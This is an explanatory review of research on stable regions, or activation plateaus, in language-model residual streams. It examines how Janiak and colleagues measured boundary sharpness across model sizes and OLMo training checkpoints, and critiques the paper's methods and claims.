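# Chatrik Singh Mangat and co-authors on how stable regions in language models change with training and model size

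## The paper and how it measures a stable region

A stable region in a language model is a set of internal states within which small changes barely alter the model's output. At the region's edge, a change of the same size alters the output a great deal. Other papers call these regions activation plateaus. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, reported finding them in trained models but not in untrained ones, with boundaries that sharpen as training continues and as models get larger.

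The six authors are Jett Janiak, Jacek Karwowski, Chatrik Singh Mangat, Giorgi Giglemiani, Nora Petrova and Stefan Heimersheim. The paper lists Karwowski and Mangat as equal contributors. Janiak, Mangat, Giglemiani and Petrova were a 2024 team at LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs), a twelve-week programme in which teams of four write a paper under an experienced researcher. Heimersheim, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, supervised them. Karwowski was at the University of Oxford. Heimersheim has since worked at FAR.AI and then Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's staff page *Stefan Heimersheim*. Heimersheim also co-wrote much of the other work on activation plateaus, so that literature is less independent than it might seem from the number of papers.

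The paper was first posted to the preprint server arXiv on 25 September 2024, five days after the programme ended. Janiak and colleagues revised it three times. The fourth version, dated 18 November, includes added appendices, one of which reports a test still described in the main text as a topic for future research. A workshop at the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference listed the work under another title, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute*. In the more cautious abstract listed there, the researchers call the experiments "preliminary" and say only that the regions "may correspond to semantic distinctions".

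### Tokens, layers and patching

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for every token that could come next. Inside the model, each token has a vector, or list of numbers. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each vector has 896 numbers and passes through 24 layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so each vector is a running total. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position an activation.

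In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into scores, called logits, for the next token.

To find out what an activation does, researchers often overwrite it and see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates one way to do this with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves some of its activations, and substitutes them for the originals in a run on the Colosseum prompt. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the overwritten activations carried information about the landmark. In activation patching, the inserted vector usually comes from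 a real prompt, whereas nearly all the vectors that Janiak and colleagues insert come from no prompt.

### Walking from one prompt to another

The method starts with two prompts, p_A and p_B. Janiak and colleagues run the model on each and save the activation of the last token after the first layer, which gives two vectors, A and B. They then run the model on p_A again, but in place of A they insert

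A + α(B − A)

for 50 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the inserted vector is A, at α = 1 it is B, and in between it moves along the straight line from one to the other. With invented vectors of two numbers each, A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 4), the value α = 0.25 gives (1.5, 1).

The remaining layers compute from the inserted vector as they normally would. The output that counts is the residual stream at the last token after the last layer, just before the unembedding. If F(X) stands for that output when the experimenter inserts X into the run on p_A, the measurement is

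d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖₂

The double bars with the subscript 2 denote the L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two points. So d(α) is how far the output has moved from its value for the unmodified prompt. Dividing d(α) by d(1), the distance at the end of the walk, gives the relative output distance. It starts at 0 and ends at 1 for every pair of prompts in every model, so all the curves are on the same scale.

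This procedure changes only the last token's activation. The earlier tokens remain those of p_A, and later layers still attend to them. If the two prompts differ only in their last token, the run at α = 1 is the same as an ordinary run on p_B. When the prompts are unrelated, as in the paper's larger experiments, the run at α = 1 instead combines p_B's last-token activation with p_A's earlier tokens.

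The choice of the first layer does not seem essential. When Janiak and colleagues patched Qwen2-1.5B after its seventh layer, the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle.

### Six pairs of sentences

The clearest illustration in the paper uses six pairs of prompts that the researchers wrote and ran through Qwen2-0.5B. The prompts in each pair differ only in their endings. The researchers intended the prompts to be dissimilar in three pairs (D1 to D3) and similar in the other three (S1 to S3).

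| Pair | Shared opening | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | The house at the end of the street was | very / in |
| D2 | He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he | was / had |
| D3 | And then she picked up the phone to call | her / him |
| S1 | She opened the dusty book and a cloud of | mist / dust |
| S2 | In the quiet library, students flipped through pages | of / in |
| S3 | The hiker reached the peak and admired the | breathtaking / spectacular |

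For D1, the model's top prediction is "quiet" after "very" and "a" after "in". As the activation moves from the first ending to the second, the output hardly changes at first, then changes sharply over a short stretch of the line, then hardly changes again. D2 and D3 show the same pattern, which Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had already seen in the older model GPT-2. For "mist" and "dust", the curve is nearly straight, so each step changes the output by about the same amount. The curves for S2 and S3 are similar to this one.

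Janiak and colleagues conclude that the two activations of a dissimilar pair lie in different stable regions separated by one boundary, and that those of a similar pair probably lie in the same region. They also checked whether the jump appears in the model's predictions. For the dissimilar pairs, they plotted the difference between the logits of the two top predictions, such as "a" and "quiet", and it changed along the walk in much the same way as d(α).

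### Maximum slope

To compare thousands of these curves, the researchers reduced each one to a single number, its maximum slope. This is the steepest rise in relative output distance anywhere along the walk.

A straight line from 0 to 1 has a slope of 1 throughout, so its maximum slope is 1. No curve can have a lower maximum, because every curve has to rise from 0 to 1 as α goes from 0 to 1. An invented example of a steeper curve is one that rises slowly to 0.1 at α = 0.46, evenly to 0.9 at α = 0.54, and slowly again to 1. The steep part rises 0.8 over a stretch of 0.08, so the maximum slope is 10.

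The measured slope also has a maximum of 49, because fifty evenly spaced points leave 49 gaps and the curve can rise at most from 0 to 1 across one gap. Even if a boundary is much narrower than a gap, its measured slope can't exceed 49.

The slope also depends on how far apart A and B are. If a boundary has a fixed width in activation space and the two activations move twice as far apart, the boundary takes up half as much of the walk and the slope doubles. Maximum slope therefore measures the width of a boundary relative to the distance between the two activations, so anyone using it to compare models has to assume that differences in this distance don't explain the differences in slope.

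### Meaning, or the last token?

The paper's abstract also claims that the regions align with semantic distinctions, so that similar prompts cluster in the same region. The six handwritten pairs are weak evidence for this. The researchers chose the labels themselves, and few readers would say that "her" and "him" are further apart in meaning than "of" and "in", yet the first pair is labelled dissimilar and the second similar. In D3, "her" and "him" do differ in what the model predicts next, which is "mom" in one case and a full stop in the other. That fits a narrower claim, that regions group activations by what the model is about to predict. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs also shrinks in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

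The straight lines are harder to interpret than the jumps. The researchers infer from the nearly straight lines in untrained models that no stable regions exist there, but from the straight line between "mist" and "dust" that both activations sit inside one region. Both inferences can be right, but the curve looks the same in either case because dividing by d(1) removes how far the output moved in total. Almost any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. Finding that d(1) is small for similar pairs and large for dissimilar pairs would settle the matter, but the paper's interpolation curves show only the ratio.

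In a larger test, described in Appendix G, Janiak and colleagues computed the maximum slope in Qwen2-0.5B for pairs of short passages from English books, then examined the pairs with the lowest and highest values. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, while pairs above 10 had different last tokens. They present this as quantitative evidence that semantic similarity and stable regions are related.

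The listed pairs are better evidence that slope depends on simpler features, such as a shared token or a line break. One of the low-slope pairs consists of "003:006 And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", which have only the word "the" in common. In the other low-slope examples, the shared token is mostly a comma, a line break or a word like "and". In 13 of the 20 listed high-slope pairs, one passage ends in a line break and the other does not. A line break followed by a new paragraph is certainly a different situation for a model than the middle of a sentence, but calling the difference "semantic" overstates it.

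The method makes this result likely. With only one layer to mix in information from the surrounding text, the activation at the last position probably still reflects mostly the last token. Two passages that both end in "the" then give nearly the same A and B, so the walk between them is short, and a short walk gives a straight line whatever the passages are about. Differences in the rest of the passages can't make up for the short walk, because every run uses the context of p_A. The high-slope pairs would be expected to end in different tokens anyway, since most randomly chosen pairs do.

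But token identity does not fully explain which differences produce a jump. "Mist" and "dust" are different tokens and still give a nearly straight line, as do the other two similar pairs. Something else must also matter, though the evidence for it is only these three pairs. A sharper test would keep the last token fixed, vary the context so that the token's meaning changes, and patch at a later layer, where information from the context has had time to reach that token. This case was still unresolved two years later. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), who build on the stable-region work in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, expect the geometry to become more complicated for the same token in slightly different contexts, and leave the question to future research.

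### Regions and polytopes

An earlier paper, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), describes one way to divide a network's internal space into pieces. It starts with networks whose neurons output zero when "off" and a value proportional to their input when "on". Each neuron therefore divides the space in two along a flat surface, and together the neurons divide it into a vast number of cells called polytopes. Inside one polytope no neuron switches, so the whole network acts as a single linear function plus a constant. Each polytope has a label made of ones and zeros, one digit per neuron, and two neighbouring polytopes normally differ in one digit.

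Stable regions appear to be far larger than polytopes. To show this, Janiak and colleagues counted switches in Qwen2-0.5B. Neurons in that model's MLPs are not strictly on or off, but the MLPs have gates, numbers whose sign plays a similar role. The researchers compared the last layer's 4,864 gates at the start and end of each walk and typically found that hundreds or thousands had changed sign, while the curves usually showed a single boundary. The paper notes that this count is a weak lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries crossed, because it covers only one of 24 layers and misses any gate that flips and then flips back.

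There is therefore good evidence that a walk across one region boundary passes through a great many polytopes. The size of the regions is less certain, because nobody measured their extent except along these lines. In the main text, the researchers call their evidence on size indirect and recommend estimating the size or number of regions directly.

Janiak and colleagues also distinguish stable regions from polytopes by saying that polytopes do not correspond to semantic differences. Black and colleagues had found a faint correspondence in a trained image classifier, where polytope boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The gap widened in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network. They also argued that neighbouring polytopes apply similar functions, and that the meaningful unit might be a group of polytopes.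 A stable region could be such a group, which would make the two accounts largely compatible.

### Where a region ends

Unlike a polytope, a stable region as the paper describes it has no exact edge, because Janiak and colleagues say that small changes inside a region lead to minimal changes in output but put no number on "small" or "minimal". Their maximum slope doesn't need those numbers, since it measures how abruptly the output changes without locating the edge of a region.

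Hiroshi Nonaka, a student writing a senior thesis on the subject, proposed a definition of a plateau in *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (January 2026). The definition starts with an activation a and the output f(a) that the network computes from it. It then takes all activations whose outputs lie in a ball of radius r around f(a). This set may have several disconnected pieces, and the plateau of a is the piece that contains a.

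The size of a plateau depends on the chosen r, and the plateau for a larger r always contains the plateau for a smaller one. On the invented curve from earlier, the plateau around A reaches α = 0.46 when r is a tenth of d(1) and 0.54 when r is nine tenths of it. On a straight-line curve, the same two choices put the edge at 0.1 and 0.9. The choice of r therefore matters little when the boundary is sharp, but it determines where the region ends when there is no boundary. Nonaka points out that the basic argument uses only the continuity of the network, so randomly initialised networks have plateaus in this sense too.

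Picking one r for a whole model is difficult. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations in various directions and recorded the smallest angle that changed the output by more than a threshold. They first tried one global threshold but abandoned it because some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost at once. On one of their measures of output change, the most responsive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. They then set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the pair's two maximum responses.

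## Five models of different sizes

The six handwritten pairs showed the jump in one small model. To test whether it also appears with other prompts and in larger models, Janiak and colleagues repeated the walk between 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages in five models. Two are open OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The other three are Qwen2 models with about 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

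Each passage was ten tokens long and came from a dataset of English books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright texts. The researchers chose this dataset because they expected it to be in most language models' training data. They also wanted text with limited variety and next tokens that are easy to understand, though they say this will matter only in future work. Passages this short tend to start and stop mid-sentence. Examples in an appendix include "before Thark, had I seen two men fight" and "the tribe of Judah, the mount Zion which".

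The 1,000 pairs give 1,000 curves for each model, which the researchers summarised by taking the median relative output distance at each α. A median works better here than an average. If every curve had the same shape but jumped at a different point on the walk, an average would turn the jumps into a gentle slope, while the median curve would keep the original shape and jump at the median position.

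In both families, the median curve was sharper in the larger models. The researchers also took the maximum slope of each pair's curve, and the median of these slopes rose with model size. They plot the medians with bars from the 25th to the 75th percentile, but in the text they report only the direction of the change.

Those bars show how much the pairs differ from one another, not the uncertainty in the median. For 1,000 pairs with a roughly bell-shaped spread, the standard error of the median would be about 3% of the bar's length, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain a clear difference between models. The small number of models is a bigger limitation. If size had no effect and each family's order were random, the two OLMo models and the three Qwen2 models would still both line up by size one time in twelve.

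### What "size" means

The five models differ in much more than their number of parameters. This table gives the differences that matter most for the experiment.

| | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B | Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 32 | 24 | 28 | 28 |
| Layers between patch and measurement | 15 | 31 | 23 | 27 | 27 |
| Numbers per activation (width) | 2,048 | 4,096 | 896 | 1,536 | 3,584 |
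| MLP neurons per layer | 8,192 | 11,008 | 4,864 | 8,960 | 18,944 |
| Attention heads per layer | 16 | 32 | 14 | 12 | 28 |
| Input and output embeddings | shared | separate | shared | shared | separate |

Attention heads are the separate units that make up a layer's attention. The last row shows whether a model uses the same lookup table for turning tokens into vectors at the start and for the unembedding at the end. The three smaller models do, while the two 7B models use separate tables.

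These tables make the parameter count a poor guide to how much of the model the experiment tests. The model uses the input table before the patch and the output table after the measurement, so neither is part of the computation between those two points. Qwen2 has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so the table in Qwen2-0.5B holds 151,936 × 896, or about 136 million, numbers, which is more than a quarter of the model's parameters. Qwen2-7B has two tables of about 545 million numbers each.

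Width and depth both double from OLMo-1B to OLMo-7B. The inserted activation passes through 31 further layers in the larger model and 15 in the smaller one. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, found that boundaries in GPT-2 Large sharpen with the number of layers crossed, so depth alone might explain the whole OLMo result.

The same problem is milder between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2-1.5B, where the larger model has four more layers and is about 70% wider. The most informative comparison is between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, because both have 27 layers between the patch and the measurement. If boundaries are also sharper in Qwen2-7B, as the reported trend for the family implies, the number of layers can't be the only cause.

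Several possible explanations remain. Qwen2-7B has activations 2.3 times as wide, about twice as many MLP neurons per layer, more than twice as many attention heads, and separate embeddings. The typical distance between two activations, which also affects the maximum slope, may differ too.

The amount of training data could also explain sharper boundaries, since Janiak and colleagues find that boundaries sharpen during training. The title of their workshop version refers to boundaries becoming sharper "with more compute", but training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a difference in compute could come from either. Their configuration table doesn't list the number of training tokens, though their training experiment provides some of this information for OLMo by plotting slope against token count for both sizes.

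Measuring OLMo-7B's residual stream after layer 16 instead of layer 32 could separate the effect of depth from that of other differences between the models. The activation would then cross 15 layers, as it does in OLMo-1B. The match would be imperfect, because the first half of a deep model may not perform the same computation as the whole of a shallow one. But if OLMo-7B still had a sharper boundary, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the number of layers.

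Comparing the two families is a rougher test. Qwen2-0.5B has about half as many parameters as OLMo-1B but eight more layers after the patch, so it should have the steeper slope if depth matters more than parameter count. The researchers plot both families on the same axes but don't discuss this comparison. It would be hard to interpret because the families also differ in vocabulary and in how they normalise activations. These differences make the shared trend a little more convincing, since it doesn't depend on one particular design.

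### Sharper boundaries or more of them

The median slope can rise without any boundary becoming sharper. In a hypothetical small model, 40% of pairs cross a boundary and have a slope of 10, while the other 60% have a slope of 1, so the median is 1. If 60% of pairs in a larger model cross an equally sharp boundary, the median becomes 10. Janiak and colleagues raise the same possibility for training, where new regions could make the combined curve look sharper.

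This may be part of the size effect, judging by a footnote in their paper on the smaller contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts in the larger Qwen2 models. If those models make more precise predictions, as the researchers suggest, a pair like "mist" and "dust" could show a jump in Qwen2-7B. The researchers interpret such a jump as a boundary between regions, so the larger model would have a boundary where the smaller one has none. Jett Janiak similarly suggested, in a forum comment listed in *All of Jett Janiak's Comments + Replies*, that regions split during training as models pick up on subtler differences between prompts and adjust their predictions.

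A histogram of maximum slopes in Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest model, has a long right tail, which the researchers identify with the pairs of passages that cross a boundary. Many pairs in this model may therefore not cross a clear boundary, so the share that do could be much higher in larger models.

The same histogram for Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B would help tell the two explanations apart. If boundaries sharpen, the pairs that already jump in the small model should jump more steeply in the larger ones. If boundaries multiply, pairs should move from the low-slope group into the tail. Both could easily happen at once. The appendix has the histogram only for the smallest model, so the safe conclusion is that a walk between two random passages tends to cross a steeper change in a larger model.

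### The hybrid at the end of the walk

A walk between two unrelated passages changes only the last token's activation, so it ends in a hybrid of the two. One pair in the appendix is "tears, their anguish, their terrors, their" and "his name be George, I'll call him Peter". At α = 1, the model is processing something close to "tears, their anguish, their terrors, Peter", and its output generally differs from its output for the second passage. Walks between the handwritten pairs do end in the model's real output for the second prompt, and Janiak and colleagues don't discuss this difference.

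A stable region also depends on the context. The later layers combine the inserted activation with information from the earlier tokens, so the same activation can be well inside a region after one passage and near a boundary after another. If the experimenter swapped the two passages, the walk would cover the same line in reverse but in a different context, and the curve could look quite different. "The regions of the residual stream" therefore means the regions for a particular set of earlier tokens.

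The output could still be changing where a curve flattens near its end, because a constant d(α) means only that the output stays the same distance from where it began. Shinkle and Heimersheim use a measure that includes the distance to both ends of the walk, and they choose prompts that differ only in the last token, which avoids the hybrid.

The hybrids don't create a size effect by themselves, because all five models received them, but they could distort one. A larger model may react more strongly to a word that doesn't fit its context, and a deeper one has more layers to combine that word with the earlier tokens. The patch also comes at a different relative depth, after a sixteenth of OLMo-1B's layers but only a thirty-second of OLMo-7B's. Running the five models on a large set of pairs that differ only in their last token would remove the hybrids and show how far the footnote's claim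 about similar prompts holds beyond the handful of handwritten examples.

### Other model families and the Gemma exception

Janiak and colleagues describe their sample as a handful of relatively small models. They report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama, "with a notable exception of Gemma", Google's family of open models. They publish no curves for any of these families and don't name the versions or sizes they tried. It is also unclear what "similar" covers, so Gemma might have shown no flat stretches at all, or shown them without the sharpening in larger models.

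Two later papers extend the range of models studied. Finlayson and colleagues used 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used six models from six families, five with between 7 and 9 billion parameters and one with 1.7 billion. Neither paper compares a small and a large model from the same family, so neither tests whether boundaries sharpen with size.

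In the second of these papers, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so at least one Gemma model has them. They don't mention the earlier Gemma exception, even though Heimersheim worked on both studies, and the methods differ in ways that might matter. In the main experiments of the 2026 paper, they rotated the activation while keeping its length fixed, instead of moving it along a straight line, and measured at the second-to-last layer because the last one "is known to behave atypically". The earlier team may also have tried a different Gemma model. Running the original straight-line walk on Gemma-2-9B, with measurements at both layers, would be an easy way to narrow down the explanation.

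## Two OLMo models followed through training

Models of different sizes also differ in depth, width and much else, so any difference between them could have several explanations. Following one model through training avoids most of this problem because its architecture stays the same. This requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, but most developers publish only the finished model.

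The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced the first OLMo models in *OLMo open language model*, which lists more than 500 published checkpoints for each base model, one for every 1,000 training steps. Janiak and colleagues could therefore repeat their walks between pairs of passages at many points in the training of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B.

### Which OLMo models

Ai2 has released several models under each name, and the researchers don't say which ones they used. The amounts of training listed in Ai2's *OLMo 7B 0424 hf* (2024) and *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) narrow down the possibilities. Context length is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once.

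| Release | Training tokens | Context length |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 2.5 trillion | 2,048 |
| OLMo 7B Twin 2T | 2 trillion | 2,048 |
| OLMo 7B April 2024 | 2.05 trillion | 4,096 |
| OLMo 7B July 2024 | 2.75 trillion | 4,096 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 trillion | 2,048 |
| OLMo 1B July 2024 | 3.05 trillion | 4,096 |

The researchers' pictures of OLMo-7B go up to 2,750 billion tokens of training, and among these 7B models only the July 2024 release was trained on that many. Their other pictures, at 50, 251 and 796 billion tokens, also fit this release. If each training step used 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, steps 12,000, 60,000 and 190,000 come at 50.3, 251.7 and 796.9 billion tokens, which round down to the labels.

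On the same assumption, 2,750 billion tokens falls between two regular checkpoints, so the last picture probably comes from the finished model. Ai2 ended the training of its newer models by using higher-quality data and lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to zero. Changes late in training may therefore reflect this final phase as well as the extra tokens.

The smaller model is harder to identify. Janiak and colleagues list OLMo-1B as using the same table for its input and output embeddings. The original OLMo-1B does this, but a fine-tuned version of the July model has separate tables, according to Ai2's *OLMo-1B-0724-SFT-hf / config.json*. So they probably used the original 1B model, unless their list describes a different release from the one they tested. If they did use the original, the two models also differ in context length, training data version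 and whether training ended with the special phase.

### Sharper with more training

With random weights, both models had median curves close to a straight line. As training went on, the curves became sharper and the median of the maximum slopes rose. Janiak and colleagues plot these slopes against the number of training tokens but give no values in the text.

A network that mostly passes the inserted vector along should produce a nearly straight line. The residual stream is a running total, so the inserted vector is still part of the sum at the end. If the layers' additions didn't depend on that vector, the output would move by the same amount at every step and the line would be perfectly straight. Training has to produce additions that hold the output still over most of the walk and move it quickly over a short stretch.

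The sharpening also seemed to level off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. The limit of 49 on the measured slope can't explain this, because OLMo-7B reaches higher slopes on the same grid of 50 points. The smaller model may lack the capacity to sharpen further, but this is a guess, because there is only one model of each size and their training recipes may differ.

OLMo-1B was trained on at least 3 trillion tokens and OLMo-7B on 2.75 trillion. If the size comparison used the finished models, more training data can't explain OLMo-7B's sharper boundaries. The levelling-off also suggests that the measured effect of size depends on when in training the models are compared, since the gap widens if one model's boundaries keep sharpening after the other's have stopped.

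As in the size comparison, the distance between the two activations could distort the maximum slope. Training changes the embeddings and the first layer, which produce those activations. If the activations move apart, the slope can rise even if no boundary narrows. Plotting the typical distance at each checkpoint would show how much this matters.

### More boundaries or narrower ones

Janiak and colleagues say the sharpening may come from the model developing more regions or from existing boundaries becoming sharper. As in the size comparison, the median slope can't distinguish between the two.

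The bars from the 25th to the 75th percentile help a little in distinguishing new boundaries from existing ones that have sharpened. Suppose that at one checkpoint 400 of the 1,000 pairs have a slope of 10 and the rest have a slope of 1. The median is 1 and the bar runs from 1 to 10. If 600 pairs have a slope of 10 at a later checkpoint, the median rises to 10 and the bar stays the same. If the original 400 boundaries become twice as sharp instead, the median stays at 1 and the top of the bar rises to 20. Real slopes vary from pair to pair, so new boundaries can also raise the top of the bar, which makes the distinction less clear. Following the same pairs across checkpoints would be a better test.

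In a footnote, the researchers mention another possible factor, which is that the jumps might be scattered along the walk early in training and later gather around one position. They write that this would affect the median curves but not the maximum slopes. They are right about the slopes, which they compute for each pair separately, but whether the median curves are affected depends on the mixture of shapes.

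When curves have the same shape but jump at different values of α, their median is as sharp as a single curve, because the middle value at each α belongs to the curve with the middle jump position. For example, if five curves jump straight from 0 to 1 at α = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their mean rises in five steps of 0.2, but their median jumps once, at α = 0.5.

Scatter in where the curves jump can affect the median when the curves have different shapes. Suppose that 400 curves are straight lines and 600 jump from 0 to 1 at positions spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. Up to α = 0.3, more than half the curves are still at 0, so the median is 0. From 0.3 to 0.7 the median follows the straight lines, and after 0.7 it is 1. If all 600 jumps move to 0.5, the median jumps straight from 0 to 1 there, although no individual curve has become steeper. A mixture of straight and jumping curves is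 quite plausible partway through training, so the concern in the footnote is reasonable, and the maximum slopes are better evidence than the median curves.

### Flat slices through OLMo-7B

A walk covers only a line. To see more of the space, Janiak and colleagues took flat slices of OLMo-7B's residual stream after the first layer at five points in training: 0, 50, 251, 796 and 2,750 billion tokens. Each slice passes through three activations, A, B and C, that the model produces for three prompts. The points in the slice are

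X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P)

where P is the point closest to C on the line through A and B. Changing α moves X along that line, and changing β moves it at right angles to the line, in the direction of C. Both run from −0.25 to 1.25, so the slice extends somewhat beyond the three activations.

In an invented example where each vector has two numbers, if A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (1, 2), then P is (1, 0) and C is at α = 0.25, β = 1. In every slice, A is at the origin, B is one unit to its right, and C is one unit above the line through A and B, however far apart the three vectors are in the model.

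The colour of each point shows how close the output is to the outputs for A, B and C. For the red component, the researchers insert X into a run on A's prompt and measure the distance between the resulting output and the output for A. They divide this distance by the largest such distance in the slice and subtract the result from 1, so A has the maximum red. They compute green the same way for B and blue for C. A point with rescaled distances of 0.1 from A, 0.9 from B and 0.8 from C would have red, green and blue components of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and would look nearly pure red.

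Each colour component comes from a run on a different prompt, so one point in the picture combines three outputs. The advantage over the walks between unrelated passages is that the model really gives all three reference outputs for its prompts. But because regions depend on the earlier tokens, a boundary might show up mainly in one colour.

With random weights, the slice is a smooth gradient from one colour to the next. In later slices, patches of solid colour appear and the transitions between them get narrower. The pictures don't show when the patches first formed, because the first trained checkpoint, at 50 billion tokens, is already almost 2% of the way through training. Ai2's example checkpoint name is for step 1,000, at about 4 billion tokens, so researchers should be able to look more closely at the beginning.

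The researchers rescale the distances within each slice, so the colours show only how large the distances are relative to each other. A patch can therefore look more uniform when the largest distance elsewhere in the slice grows, even if the outputs inside the patch get no closer together. That largest distance may well come from a corner of the slice, far from any activation the model produced, and a single extreme output there would make the rest of the picture look more uniform.

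Vectors in the middle of a slice may also be unusually short. Janiak and colleagues note that real activations lie close to a sphere around the origin, and they argue that most straight lines between activations stay close to that sphere because the space has so many dimensions. This holds only if the activations point in fairly similar directions. The midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 29% shorter than either, and the centre of three such vectors is 42% shorter. Short vectors could therefore explain some of what happens between the patches, but probably not all of it, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus while keeping the length fixed.

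### Do regions split?

The slices support the claim that boundaries get sharper, at least relative to the distances between the three activations. The evidence that the number of regions grows is weaker. An appendix contains 18 more sets of slices, each through a different triple of activations. Janiak and colleagues say that some "hint at" regions splitting during training, and they single out one set as the clearest case, but they don't count the regions in any set.

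Such splits are hard to confirm from pictures. The activations A, B and C change as the weights change, so the slices from two checkpoints are different planes, and no point in one corresponds exactly to a point in the other. Two patches that look separate may also be joined outside the plane, just as a flat cut through a horseshoe can leave two separate pieces. A boundary between two outputs equally far from all three references would not show in the colours.

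Janiak's forum comment on splitting is more definite, but it gives Janiak's own view rather than a joint statement. Janiak also believes that predictions from the same region become more similar during training, so that "stable regions become more stable", and suggests that error correction may be the reason.

As the regions become more stable, the maximum slope can increase even if the boundary between them doesn't narrow, because every relative curve rises by exactly 1 in total. Suppose a curve rises by 0.2 on each side of a boundary that takes up 0.08 of the walk. The remaining rise of 0.6 gives a slope of 7.5 across the boundary. If the curve later rises by only 0.1 on each side, the slope across the same boundary is 10.

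Janiak cites animations of the slices as evidence of growing stability. If the animations use the same rescaling as the printed slices, they show only that outputs within a region become more similar relative to the largest difference in the slice. Plotting the unrescaled distances would show whether the outputs also become more similar in absolute terms.

### Other measures across checkpoints

Li, Agrawal and colleagues also followed language models through training, using different measures, and one of their results bears on the distance problem. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), they studied checkpoints of the Pythia models and of OLMo-2, the next generation of OLMo. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a model's representations spread, and how quickly the variation falls off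 from the strongest direction to the weakest. The representations first collapsed into fewer directions, then expanded into many more, and later were compressed again. The pattern was similar across layers.

If sharpness simply followed this spread, it should have gone up and down with it, but Janiak and colleagues report that the curves kept getting sharper. This makes the spread of the activations only slightly less likely as an explanation, because effective rank counts directions and doesn't measure the distance between two activations, and because the early collapse could have ended before 50 billion tokens. Nobody has run the interpolation test on the same OLMo-2 checkpoints to compare sharpness and spread directly.

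Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They placed a small frame of points around an input, passed it through the network, and counted how many neurons were on for some points and off for others. This count, called local complexity, measures how densely polytope boundaries cluster around the input. They also searched for small changes to the token embeddings that would make the model's next-token prediction wrong.

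In Pythia-1.4B, local complexity fell during training while the model became more resistant to these changes, and the researchers report the same trend in other Pythia sizes. This fits the idea that real activations end up in regions where the output varies less. But local complexity is measured only close to an input, so it can't show whether the output changes more abruptly somewhere between two inputs.

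Fahradyan and colleagues attribute the change to massive activations, a few numbers in the residual stream that grow far larger than the rest and push it away from the points where neurons switch. When they set the six largest to zero in Pythia-160M, local complexity rose from about 2,480 to 3,260, while zeroing six random activations barely changed it. Resistance to the attack was limited in the same test, with only 6.6% of the model's predictions surviving even when nothing was removed. A model can therefore be stable in most directions and still change its prediction after a small step in another.

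## Later experiments on what produces the boundaries

Janiak and colleagues measured how sharp the boundaries are, but their main experiments don't show which parts of a model produce them. The project grew out of a hypothesis about this. In July 2024, two months before the stable-regions paper, Heimersheim and Mendel argued in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024) that language models probably need a way to correct small errors in their activations, and that such a mechanism would appear from outside as plateaus. Heimersheim ran the experiments and planned to continue them with the LASR Labs team.

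### Noise from overlapping features

The argument starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French, that the model represents as a direction in activation space. A space with 768 dimensions has only 768 perpendicular directions, so in a model with 20,000 features, the directions must overlap slightly. Whenever one feature is active, later layers therefore also read small false values for many others. If they treated those values as real, the errors would grow from layer to layer.

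Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) include an error-correction circuit for suppressing this noise in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. One step of their proof assumes that the number of active features is below the cube root of the number of dimensions. That limit would be about 9 for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, but Heimersheim and Mendel estimate that a real activation has around 100 active features. The mismatch doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the proof is about the limit of very wide networks, but the theory isn't enough to determine what GPT-2 does.

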